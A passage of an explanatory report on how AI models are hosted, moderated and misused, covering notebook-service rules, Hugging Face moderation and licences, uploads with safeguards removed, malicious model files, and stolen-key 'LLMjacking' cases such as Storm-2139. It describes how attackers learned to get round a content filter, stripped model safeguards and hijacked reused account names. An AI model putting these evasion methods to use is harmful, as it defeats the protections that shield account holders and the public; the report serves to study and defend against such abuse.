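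If Google did search for the name, it would have stopped a researcher who mentioned PygmalionAI in a comment but could have missed the same weights under another name. In July 2026, the Hugging Face page for *pygmalion-7b*, one copy of the model, listed Colab and Kaggle among the places to run it. This does not show that Google now allows the model, because Hugging Face and Google set their rules separately.

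Google's enforcement has also affected users of ordinary software. In *Google Colab*, a thread on the support forum for the file-copying program rclone, free-tier users described losing their sessions while moving files between cloud storage services, which several had done before without trouble. Google's notice attributed this to code disallowed on the free tier and included a way to appeal and a link to buy compute units. One user lost the session after connecting a storage account but before copying anything, which suggests that Google had detected the program or the connection rather than heavy traffic. Another user at first suspected heavy traffic and limited the transfer speed, but the session still ended after five minutes.

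Google says it does not end every session that matches its descriptions. It also does not publish its usage limits, partly because they change with demand. A free user whose session ends without a specific notice may therefore have broken a rule, reached a limit or lost the machine to another user.

These cases come from press reports and from users who complained. They do not show how many sessions Google stops, how often it does so by mistake or how many appeals succeed. Outsiders would need enforcement figures from Google to find out. Evidence from 2026 about language models is even more limited. In February, KoboldAI warned users of sudden disconnections and said that Colab's terms do not allow some models, but did not name the models. In July, datawookie reported no trouble getting a processor.

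### Kaggle and molab

Kaggle, which Google also owns, runs data-science competitions and gives participants free notebooks, limited mainly by a weekly quota. Packt's *Getting the most out of Notebooks*, a chapter of a guide to Kaggle, lists the quota as 30 hours on Google's AI chips and a varying number of hours on graphics processors. The quota applies equally to cryptocurrency mining and coursework, so Kaggle can ration its machines without working out what each user is doing.

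Some Kaggle competitions require entrants to submit a notebook that runs on Kaggle's own machines. According to a description of these contests on Hugging Face, organisers may restrict running time, outside data and internet access. Without internet access, the notebook cannot fetch weights from a hub or send prompts to an outside model while it runs. The restriction is meant to keep the competition fair, but a notebook host could also use it to directly control which models people can load, though Colab leaves internet access on.

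The software company marimo runs a newer service, molab, and published its current rules in June 2026. marimo's *molab restrictions on use* (2026) repeats most of Colab's list, including the ban on deepfakes, and is stricter in several ways. It forbids "any kind of subjectively problematic media content", which is too broad for users to know in advance what it covers. It also bars accounts from several countries and regions, including China, Russia and Iran.

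Two of molab's rules matter particularly for language models. Users may not resell or pass on access to the AI endpoints that molab provides, and they may not open its machines to outside traffic. The second rule seems to forbid a setup like KoboldCpp's, where the notebook produces a link that other software can call. A free Colab user who does this risks losing the session, while marimo may ban a molab user's account without notice. If a molab user only replaces the notebook editor with another interface, the penalty is losing the notebook session.

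A suspended molab user has 14 days to appeal. If they miss the deadline, marimo permanently deletes the account and its data. The rules do not describe how marimo detects abuse or what it may inspect.

### What survives a stopped session

When Google ends a Colab session, it deletes the virtual machine and everything stored on it, including downloaded weights and fine-tuned models. Someone who has been fine-tuning a model for nine hours and last saved a copy elsewhere after eight loses an hour's work.

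The notebook itself survives because Colab keeps it in Google Drive or loads it from GitHub, and the original weights are still on the hub. KoboldCpp keeps the conversation in the user's browser, and KoboldAI advises people to download it before closing or refreshing the page. Users can also keep a model in Google Drive. Ivonblog recommends this for image generators because the next session can then start within two minutes, although the files take up about 10 of Drive's 15 free gigabytes.

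A user whose session is stopped therefore loses time and computing power, but rarely the model. Someone Google has shut out can load the same weights on another company's machine. The Decoder made this point about deepfakes in 2022, when many cloud providers already rented out powerful graphics processors fairly cheaply. People who can't afford to rent one lose the most.

Colab's usage limits apply to machines that Google manages for the service. Google tells users who want to avoid these limits to buy a dedicated machine from its cloud business or connect the Colab page to their own computer. In the second case, the user still works in Google's notebook, but the weights and the running model are on a machine that Google cannot shut down.

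## Observation of model hubs

The Hugging Face hub held more than three million models in September 2026, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026). Its model pages, discussions and recent download counts are public, so researchers can study what people upload and what the staff remove. They cannot study traffic on Bedrock or Colab this way.

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) examines how three hosts dealt with controversial uploads: Hugging Face; GitHub, where programmers share code; and Civitai, a hub for image generators. It draws on published policies, terms of service and forum discussions, mostly from before 2024. Its cases all caused public arguments, so they are weak evidence about routine decisions.

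### GPT-4chan

In summer 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned the open-weight language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from /pol/, a 4chan forum known for far-right and racist content. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run a bot that posted more than 30,000 messages on /pol/ before he switched it off. He described this as a prank.

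Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or type prompts into a demonstration box on its page. A graduate student tried the box four times with harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a single racist slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case, only year-old terms of service that let it remove anything it had "a concern" about. Staff used the model's discussion page to debate what to do, and Kilcher could defend the project there. After three days the chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment, but he was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demonstration box and one-click deployment.

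Hugging Face's staff eventually blocked all access to the model, explaining that they could not find a licence or gate that would limit its use to research. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study how to detect hate speech. The block stopped new downloads but did not affect existing copies.

### Why models are hard to moderate

A moderator can look at a photograph or post to see what it contains, but can't do the same with a model file, which is a long list of numbers. Gorwa and Veale point out that the file can still store content. Language models memorise some of their training text, and researchers have found that GPT-J memorised at least 1% of its training data. If the training data includes illegal material, a hub that stores the model may also be storing that material in a form that the right prompt can recover.

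A model can also produce information that no single document contained, for example by combining scattered posts into a profile of a private person. A moderator could find such output only by guessing which prompts to try, and might not have access to the training data.

The other difficulty is that people can use the same model for many purposes. Gorwa and Veale describe three things a moderator could judge:

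- what the uploader intended the model for;
- how people have already misused it;
- what people could do with it.

Intended use is the easiest to judge because the model's title and description often reveal it, but a dishonest uploader can write a misleading description. The hub needs outside evidence to learn about actual misuse. Judging models by what they could do would count against almost every capable language model, because any of them could write a threatening letter.

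### How hubs moderate models

Gorwa and Veale found that the three hosts mainly used licences, access restrictions, automated checks and public discussion of their rules.

Hugging Face's content policy lets it restrict uploads that break an applicable licence. In 2023 it removed a model that apparently generated audio of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. The model was based on a software project whose licence prohibited religious and political activities, and Hugging Face staff cited that licence. Hugging Face at first redacted its record of the removal request. After press coverage, it revealed part of the record and said the rights holder had made the request. It is unclear whether officials applied pressure.

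GitHub had received a similar request from China in 2021, based on Chinese law, and apparently refused to remove the software worldwide. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a hub should enforce whatever licence an uploader chooses, because its staff then have to interpret vague terms such as "political". They suggest that a hub at least limit itself to an approved list of licences.

Hosts often make a model harder to reach instead of removing it. They can switch off its demonstration box, require visitors to log in or show it less prominently in search results. In 2018 GitHub seems to have required an account to download FaceSwap, but it dropped the requirement the following year. In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, which generated fake nude images of women, but other copies were still on the site in autumn 2023.

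Civitai checks uploaded images automatically with Amazon's image-recognition service. Under its 2023 rules, human reviewers also checked new images from models that represented a real person or a child, but only if the uploader had labelled the model that way. Someone who wanted to make abusive images had no reason to add the label. Language-model hubs have even less to scan, because a model's page may show no examples of its output.

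When Civitai tightened its rules, one user spent an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared. In 2024 Civitai introduced Vault, a storage feature that lets users keep a model after it is deleted from the public site.

Public discussion has changed some rules. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email software. Security researchers objected because publishing such code after a fix is released is normal practice in their field. GitHub put a draft policy out for comment, then narrowed it to cases where attackers use GitHub's servers to deliver harmful software.

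Hosts cannot discuss every removal at such length, and sometimes they do not try to. Hugging Face kept GPT-4chan's page and discussion online, but removed the discussions of the Xi models along with the models. Gorwa and Veale suggest a standard complaint form that sets out the evidence a hub needs about a model's harms. This would help small teams, but someone would still have to test the claims.

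### How gating works

On Hugging Face, the uploader decides whether to gate a model. If it is gated, users must log in, accept the uploader's conditions and share their contact details before they can download the files. The uploader can have requests approved automatically or review each one. For Llama 2, Meta supplied a list of approved email addresses, and Hugging Face gave access to the people on it.

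A gate records who accepted the terms, which strengthens the uploader's position in a legal dispute. It is less useful for keeping out someone who lies. When Gorwa and Veale examined Hugging Face, it did not verify contact details, and they warned that such a gate could be "friction theatre".

A gate applies to one page on the hub and does not cover copies of the weights uploaded to other pages. Suppose Meta approves a user who downloads a Llama model, compresses it and uploads the smaller version to their own account. That version has no gate unless the user adds one, so a stranger can download it without contacting Meta. The uploader may have broken the licence, and Meta can ask Hugging Face to remove the copy if Meta finds it.

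People can also share copies of a model outside the hub. Meta at first restricted its original LLaMA model to researchers, but people soon shared it through BitTorrent, a system in which users exchange files directly. Re-uploads also make it harder for a developer to recall a model later, because copies remain outside the developer's control.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025 in a sample of popular models.

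### What people download

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Their study covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which explains the access but also means the study is not independent of the hub.

Downloads are heavily concentrated. One study of a model hub collected the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in total. These made up about 0.15% of the hub's models but received almost half of all downloads.

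To measure concentration among developers, Longpre and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists apply to markets. It is the sum of the squared shares:

index = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Here *s* is each developer's share of downloads. If 100 developers have 1% each, the index is 0.01. If one developer has half of all downloads and 50 others have 1% each, it is 0.255. A monopoly gives an index of 1.

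The index fell sharply after 2022 and began to rise again in 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40–60% of downloads before late 2022, but then lost share to independent users and online communities. Chinese companies later gained a larger share. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from China received 17.1% of downloads and those from the United States 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team alone received about 14%.

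More than 22% of recent downloads came from three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, for example by compressing them to fit on a home computer. A user who wants a DeepSeek model may therefore download a file that someone else has compressed. The user cannot check that file against DeepSeek's published fingerprint, because compression changes the weights. They have to trust the group that repackaged it or compress the original themselves.

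These figures measure downloads, which are only a rough guide to use. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download of a model per user per day, but automated systems still distort the totals. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads an old Meta model whenever vLLM's developers run their tests. To reduce this effect, Longpre and colleagues based their main rankings only on downloads within a year of a model's creation, which also excludes downloads by people who still use older models.

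The hub's records do not show whether a company that downloaded a model once now offers it to a million customers from its own servers, or whether a student who downloaded ten models ever ran any of them. They also do not include prompts or copies shared elsewhere. The study left out models that were no longer public when the researchers collected their data, so its download history cannot show how popular a removed model had been.

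### Licences that change or disappear

People who modify a model often replace or omit its licence. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these changes across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the labels that connect a modified model to its "parent". One model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, many made by outside developers.

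Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from a parent model to the models derived from it. For example, models under Meta's Llama 3 licence tend to have descendants labelled Apache 2.0. Some of these changes conflict with the original terms. Meta's conditions still apply when a fine-tuner replaces its licence with Apache 2.0, but the next user may not know about them.

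Many models have no stated licence. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found licence information for 128,157 models and none for 188,976, or about 60% of its dataset. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models in which only 32% specified a licence. The share without a licence is smaller when measured by downloads, because popular models are better documented. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, 31% of downloads in 2025 were of models without a documented licence.

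*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced supply chains from training datasets through models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub. In 91,067 of 232,270 chains (39%), a licence that was unknown at an earlier stage became a definite one later. A company that checks only the application's label could therefore conclude that it has permission that nobody upstream gave.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) measured how often a model's type of licence was still in place in the applications that used it.

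| Type of licence on the model | Applications that kept it |
|---|---|
| Permissive, with few conditions | 91.9% |
| Copyleft, which requires modified versions to stay open | 25.3% |
| Share-alike, a similar condition common for data and creative works | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning licences with limits on use | 0.4% |

The last row matters most for misuse because it includes licences that ban particular uses. The figure probably overstates how often developers break these licences, because an application's label may cover only its own code, while the model's conditions still apply to the weights it downloads. The finding is better evidence that users do not see the restrictions than that developers have violated them.

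Even simple licence conditions are often lost between a model and the applications that use it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 2,104 links to applications from models that included a full licence text and a proper copyright notice. Of these links, 121 (5.75%) kept the notice.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Some uploaders modify models to stop them from refusing harmful requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Keyword searches and a review of prolific accounts produced 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 sorted into categories.

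| Type of upload | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Models made by merging others | 547 |
| Datasets for harmful training | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

GPT-5 rejected 5,367 candidates, about 30%, as false matches. That rate is a reason for caution about the count in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which gathered 17,104 "uncensorship-related" language models from Hugging Face. Its search terms included the names of mainstream models as well as words such as "lewd", so the total counts candidates and may include many ordinary models. Searches can also miss modified models whose uploaders do not advertise the changes.

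The 12,360 uploads make up well under 1% of the more than two million models the hub held in late 2025. According to 10a Labs, uploads of new originals rose from an average of about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool that automated most of the work came into use in November 2025.

10a Labs argues that copying makes these models hard to remove. Other users compressed and re-uploaded each original 2.4 times on average, and some copies are on Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models. If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies remain available.

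Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies of models with safeguards removed, so Hugging Face could remove about half of these copies by acting against those accounts. One of the accounts, responsible for 936 copies, disappeared from the hub after 10a Labs collected its data. However, other users could upload the files again, and removing whole accounts would also delete harmless work. Another of the three had more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted only 364 as copies of models with safeguards removed.

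10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The other 1,232 could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of the total.

Ollama appeared in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models. Easy installation may therefore matter more to application developers than the number of models available. These figures do not show how many people used the applications or whether anyone was harmed.

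### Malicious files and reused names

Model files in an older format called pickle can contain code as well as weights, and a computer may run that code when it opens the file. An attacker can use this to steal passwords or take control of the machine. A newer format, safetensors, stores the weights without executable code, but it does not protect users who also run other code supplied with a model.

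Hugging Face scans uploaded files and displays warnings about suspicious ones, but a warning does not always block the download. Scanners also miss some attacks. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. The harmful instructions ran before loading failed at a damaged part of the file. Hugging Face removed the models after ReversingLabs reported them.

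An attacker who can take over a trusted name may not need to fool a scanner. Hugging Face identifies a model by its uploader's account name followed by the model's name. If the uploader deletes the account, someone else may be able to register its name and upload a different model at the same address. Any program that still requests that address will then download the new model.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that it had found models in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered account names like these and uploaded files containing their own code. When they deployed the models through the catalogues, the code ran on the cloud machines. On Google's service, the code had access only to an isolated environment with limited permissions.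 Google then began checking daily for models whose original accounts had disappeared.

This controlled demonstration shows that a familiar catalogue can offer a model without controlling the account that supplies it. A customer may assume that Google or Microsoft has checked the file, while the catalogue relies on whoever currently holds the account name on the hub. The demonstration is not evidence that criminals had used the method.

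The weakness can spread further because many programs also download models by name. Research cited in *When Models Meet Users* found that critical vulnerabilities in open-source AI repositories can pass to the projects that build on them. A catalogue can reduce the risk by storing its own copy of a model or by requesting one exact version and checking its fingerprint. It would still inherit any malicious code already in that version, so it also has to inspect the file. Isolating the deployed model, as AWS does in SageMaker JumpStart, limits the damage if these checks fail.

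### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for 12.93 billion dollars. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reported that about 11.9 billion of this was for the company and about 1 billion was in shares to encourage staff to stay.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer and continue to support different clouds and chips. He wrote that Nvidia's processors "will not be required" to build on the hub or deploy models through it.

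Nvidia could keep these promises and still gain less obvious advantages. The Indian Express reported that social media commenters expected Nvidia to be able to make the hub's models run fastest on its own chips. The newspaper also suggested that rival chip makers, which use the hub to test and promote their hardware, might be less willing to rely on it. Nvidia also competes with other uploaders because it has shared more than 500 models there.

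A new owner could also change how the hub moderates models, which ones it promotes and how it uses its records of who downloads what. Huang's assurances about openness and hardware do not rule out these changes. Users could move public models to another hub, but they would have to update the many programs that request the models from Hugging Face by name.

The US Department of Justice has asked how the purchase would affect competition, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from late October 2026. Two people familiar with the matter said officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. The department was also continuing a wider investigation of Nvidia, which included its December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers.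 Nvidia had promised to keep that software open as well.

Such inquiries are common in large mergers and do not always lead to a lawsuit. The Indian Express also expected scrutiny in Europe. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so on that timetable Hugging Face still belonged to its existing owners in December 2026.

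## Cases of misuse on hosted services

The operator of a hosted service, unlike that of a model hub, can see how people use its models, but outsiders learn of misuse only when the operator, a victim or a security company discloses it. In many of the cases published since 2024, the attackers had stolen a customer's account. Their requests appeared to come from a paying company, and the operator had to work out that someone else was sending them.

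### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images with DALL-E, an OpenAI model that Microsoft ran on its Azure OpenAI Service. The service also offered OpenAI's language models, which customers could call with the same type of key.

According to Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), the group had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but Microsoft does not know how the group got all of them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes credentials that customers had exposed and the group had collected from public sources.

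Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and sorts its members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software, and providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often at several price levels. A user typed a description of an image into a simple program, and a relay server passed the request to Azure with a stolen key. The software also showed when Azure's content filter blocked a prompt, which helped the group learn to get around the filter. Microsoft alleges that the group generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

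Microsoft has not disclosed which of its monitoring systems, if any, detected the misuse. It said only that the signal was prohibited content made with customers' keys. In early 2025 Azure stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days unless the customer had an exemption, so investigators probably had some recent traffic to examine.

A search for prohibited content can miss part of a group like this. In the amended complaint, Microsoft lists seven alleged end users it had not yet named and accuses four of them of making harmful images. The other three seem to have used the stolen access without making anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so a classifier would have had nothing to flag. Microsoft found them only after it filed the original lawsuit.

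### Microsoft's lawsuit and its outcome

In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that the company revoked the group's access when it discovered the misuse, and that it also strengthened its safeguards. But the group had taken keys from several customers and could return with another key. To prevent that, Microsoft targeted the software and websites that the members shared.

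Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* lists federal laws on computer fraud, copyright, trademarks and racketeering among the grounds. By 10 January 2025 a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on.

The seizure also produced new leads. Members speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others published the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs.

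On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants in its civil case: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It alleges that they developed or supplied the tools. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For a similar reason it dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois, though it could bring them again.

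The complaint also describes activity beyond Azure. Microsoft alleges that Yuen had a version of the relay software for Google's cloud, along with what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and that Krysiak's and Tấn's versions worked with several companies' AI services. Removing the group from one service would not have stopped it from using the others.

Techedt (2025) reported that Microsoft traced the operation using public information and content provenance tools, then referred the case to the authorities. The tools read labels embedded in an image to show where it came from, and Azure attached such labels to the images it generated. The group's software could remove the labels, but the relay server first saved a copy of the image with its label intact.

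Microsoft claims in the July 2026 copy of *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* that it cut off the group's revenue by seizing its domains. The entry mentions no arrest, conviction or court judgment against any of the defendants. Microsoft would probably have mentioned any such results, since the same page records arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases.

Microsoft is also the only source for the claim about revenue. When the lawsuit became public, Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, called it a positive move in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, but was not sure it would matter in the end.

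### The first reports of stolen model access

Storm-2139 is an example of what security companies call LLMjacking, in which an intruder runs AI models through someone else's account and leaves the owner to pay. The security company Sysdig introduced the term in May 2024. According to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*, Sysdig had watched an attacker break into a network, steal AWS credentials and try to use Claude. The attacker had a program that checked whether stolen credentials worked on any of ten AI services. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day.

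The following month, another security company, Permiso, opened a Bedrock account and left the key in a public file on GitHub as a trap. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reported that intruders began trying the key within minutes. About 40 days later, they sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Most were sexual role-play with invented characters, and a small percentage involved child sexual abuse. Permiso concluded that someone was probably running a chatbot service on the account.

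On the day the leaked key appeared in a public file, AWS found it and warned Permiso, before there was any suspicious traffic to classify. AWS restricted the key on 1 August, about five weeks after the experiment began. By Permiso's timing, the surge came a few days later, which suggests that the restrictions did not block Bedrock. AWS responded that its services had worked as designed and that the researchers had deliberately ignored security advice.

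Permiso could read the prompts only because it had switched on prompt logging. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, a guide last modified in May 2025, advises customers to set up this logging if they need it, and notes that intruders rarely turn it on. Without it, a victim can see from ordinary account records that someone called a model, but not what they asked. AWS also sells a detection service that looks for unusual use of models. The account holder is responsible for the charges from an intruder's use of models.

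### Larger bills in 2026

In May 2026 an intruder used a stolen cloud identity to send nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, before the host's rate limit slowed the traffic. Many of the requests seemed to come from the intruder's own customers. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* takes the case from a report by the security company CrowdStrike, which did not name the cloud service.

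The cloud service at first refused the intruder access to the models. The intruder then gained wider permissions and completed the steps the service required before first use. Such steps, like the usage form for Claude on Bedrock, help a host vet honest applicants but offer little protection once an intruder controls an account that can pass them.

Google published the largest figures for charges from stolen AI access in November 2026, drawing on its threat researchers and Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reported that Mandiant had handled several of these incidents that year in finance, retail, technology and transport. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and some bills reached $1 million before the intruders lost access.

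One attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges, or roughly $2,000 a minute. A company that checks its spending every morning could incur the full amount before noticing the attack.

Companies that do not use AI are also at risk. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the intruder switched them on. That change is a clearer warning than a rise in traffic, because a company with no AI applications has no legitimate reason to turn these services on. Mandiant advises companies to watch for such changes first.

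Cancelling a stolen key may not be enough, because any accounts the intruder has created will still work. Computertrends' *Novým atraktivním cílem hackerů je výpočetní výkon umělé inteligence*, a Czech report on research by the security company Fortinet, describes an intruder who used an administrator's AWS key to create a new user and subscribe it to models. In one of Google's cases, an intruder created an account that looked like an internal tool for reducing bills.

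The customer, the host and the developer can each notice different signs of misuse. The customer knows what its staff normally do and can cancel keys and delete accounts. The host sees the requests and can set rate limits or suspend the customer's account, but a sudden rise in use may only mean that the customer has launched a popular product. On Bedrock, the developer does not see the requests. Stolen access used for ordinary-looking work is the hardest misuse to detect from a single request, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for storing traffic.

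### Resellers

Google's researchers found that the people who break into accounts are often not the ones who profit from the models. Other groups collect the stolen access and resell it to subscribers. One reseller charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost between $100 and $250. Google believes the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. At $2 a call, as in the million-dollar case, $60 would pay for 30 calls.

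The attacker in that case was supplying this reseller. The reseller has announced several outages to its subscribers. Google's researchers think these probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys. The reseller would then have needed new keys to continue.

Resale of stolen keys weakens the rules that hosts and developers set on who can use a model. Someone whom Anthropic has suspended, or who lives in a country it does not serve, can buy access from a reseller, and the host sees only the name of the company whose key was stolen. If the host suspends the account, that company loses its service and the reseller's customer moves to another stolen key.

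Resellers also look for models that companies run on their own machines. The security company Pillar Security put decoy servers online and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reported that the attackers looked for servers that were open to the internet without a password. Pillar linked the attacks to a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40–60%.

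The owner of an exposed server may get no warning from a host or developer, because neither operates the model. The owner pays for the machine whether or not outsiders use it, so the theft may show up as slow answers instead of a larger bill.

### Models inside a breached cloud

An intruder can also run their own model in a victim's cloud environment. In September 2026 Google's researchers reported that suspected China-linked hackers were running AI models inside cloud environments they had broken into. The researchers suspect a group they call UNC6508, which has spied on academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, noted that this gave the hackers free computing power and reduced outside monitoring.

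The prompts never reach a managed endpoint, but the cloud provider can record that the account is using more processors. The victim can also notice machines that none of its staff started. An investigator who reaches the machine before the intruder deletes it may also find the model and its files.

Google published a second case that month of an intruder using a victim's cloud as a base. The intruder, who was probably after money, used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to build a system of agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that the agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. Mandiant's investigators traced the campaign back to the break-in.

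### Misuse of a developer's own service

State-backed hackers have also used Google's Gemini models. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported that groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had come to rely on language models to research and target victims, and that Google had shut down repeated attempts to misuse Gemini. Google develops the model, runs the service and employs the threat researchers, so it can connect a suspicious account with what it knows about a hacking group and close the account.

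A host that runs another company's model may have to combine information from several organisations to investigate misuse. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft had the traffic, its customers knew which requests were not theirs, and Google presumably had the records for any keys stolen from its own customers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) also covers distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. Each question may be harmless on its own, so the operator would have to detect distillation from the number or pattern of questions, which is harder if the copier spreads them over many accounts.

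### Who noticed and who acted

A dash marks details that the accounts described above leave out.

| Case | Route | First detector | Signal | Who cut access | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Managed endpoint on Azure, with stolen keys | Microsoft | Prohibited images made with customers' keys | Microsoft | On discovery, according to Microsoft |
| Permiso's decoy, 2024 | Bedrock, with a deliberately leaked key | AWS | Key in a public file | AWS restricted the key, apparently without blocking Bedrock | Warning the same day, restrictions after about five weeks |
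| CrowdStrike's case, May 2026 | Cloud catalogue, with a stolen identity | – | – | The host's rate limit slowed the requests | Two minutes |
| Million-dollar bill, 2026 | Reseller, with stolen keys | – | – | Probably the victim | – |
| Pillar Security's decoys, 2025–26 | Exposed servers, for resale | Pillar Security | Attacks on decoys | – | – |
| UNC6508, 2026 | Self-deployed models in breached clouds | Google | – | – | – |
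| Theft of credentials, 2026 | AI coding chatbot, used from a breached cloud | Mandiant traced it | – | – | – |
| State-backed use of Gemini | Developer's own service | Google | – | Google | – |

Microsoft and Google appear often in this section because they have large investigation teams and publish their results. Both also benefit from cases that show them catching criminals. Sysdig, Permiso, Pillar, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Mandiant sell protection against the attacks they describe. Figures such as "up to $1 million" come from the worst incidents, so they are good evidence that such losses can happen but do not show what a typical victim loses.

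Decoys give a fuller record, because researchers can log every request. Permiso's decoy showed how quickly intruders try a leaked key and what they do with the model. But decoys are built to be easy targets, so they cannot show how often attackers succeed against a company with ordinary security.

The number of published cases also cannot be used to rank the routes by safety. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model on a managed endpoint and another 1,000 misuse a downloaded one. The host detects 200 cases in the first group and publishes 20. Nobody logs the second group's prompts, but police happen to find five cases on seized computers, and these are published. The managed endpoint would then have four times as many published cases for the same amount of misuse. If the host detected more misuse and published more cases as a result, its service would look even less safe.

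## Cases of withdrawal

A withdrawal is an unplanned removal of a model, or of one customer's access to it. Hosts usually announce a planned retirement weeks or months ahead, but a withdrawal can take effect within hours. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. The other cases in the table affected fewer people.

| Withdrawal | Who decided | Who lost access | What stayed available |
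|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic then shut out everyone | All customers on all routes | Other Claude models |
| Anthropic's models in US government work, early 2026 | The Trump administration, as a customer | Federal agencies, and defence contractors on Pentagon work | The models, for other customers |
| Azure services for an Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Microsoft, as host | One unit | Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military |
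| OpenAI's models in Cursor, announced August 2026 | OpenAI, as developer | Cursor and its users | Other developers' models in Cursor |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Microsoft, as developer | People who had not yet downloaded it | Copies already downloaded |

Five cases are too few to show how often withdrawals happen, and all five were unusual enough to make the news. Hosts and developers also suspend ordinary customers for breaking their terms, but those suspensions rarely become public.

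### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safety classifiers and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

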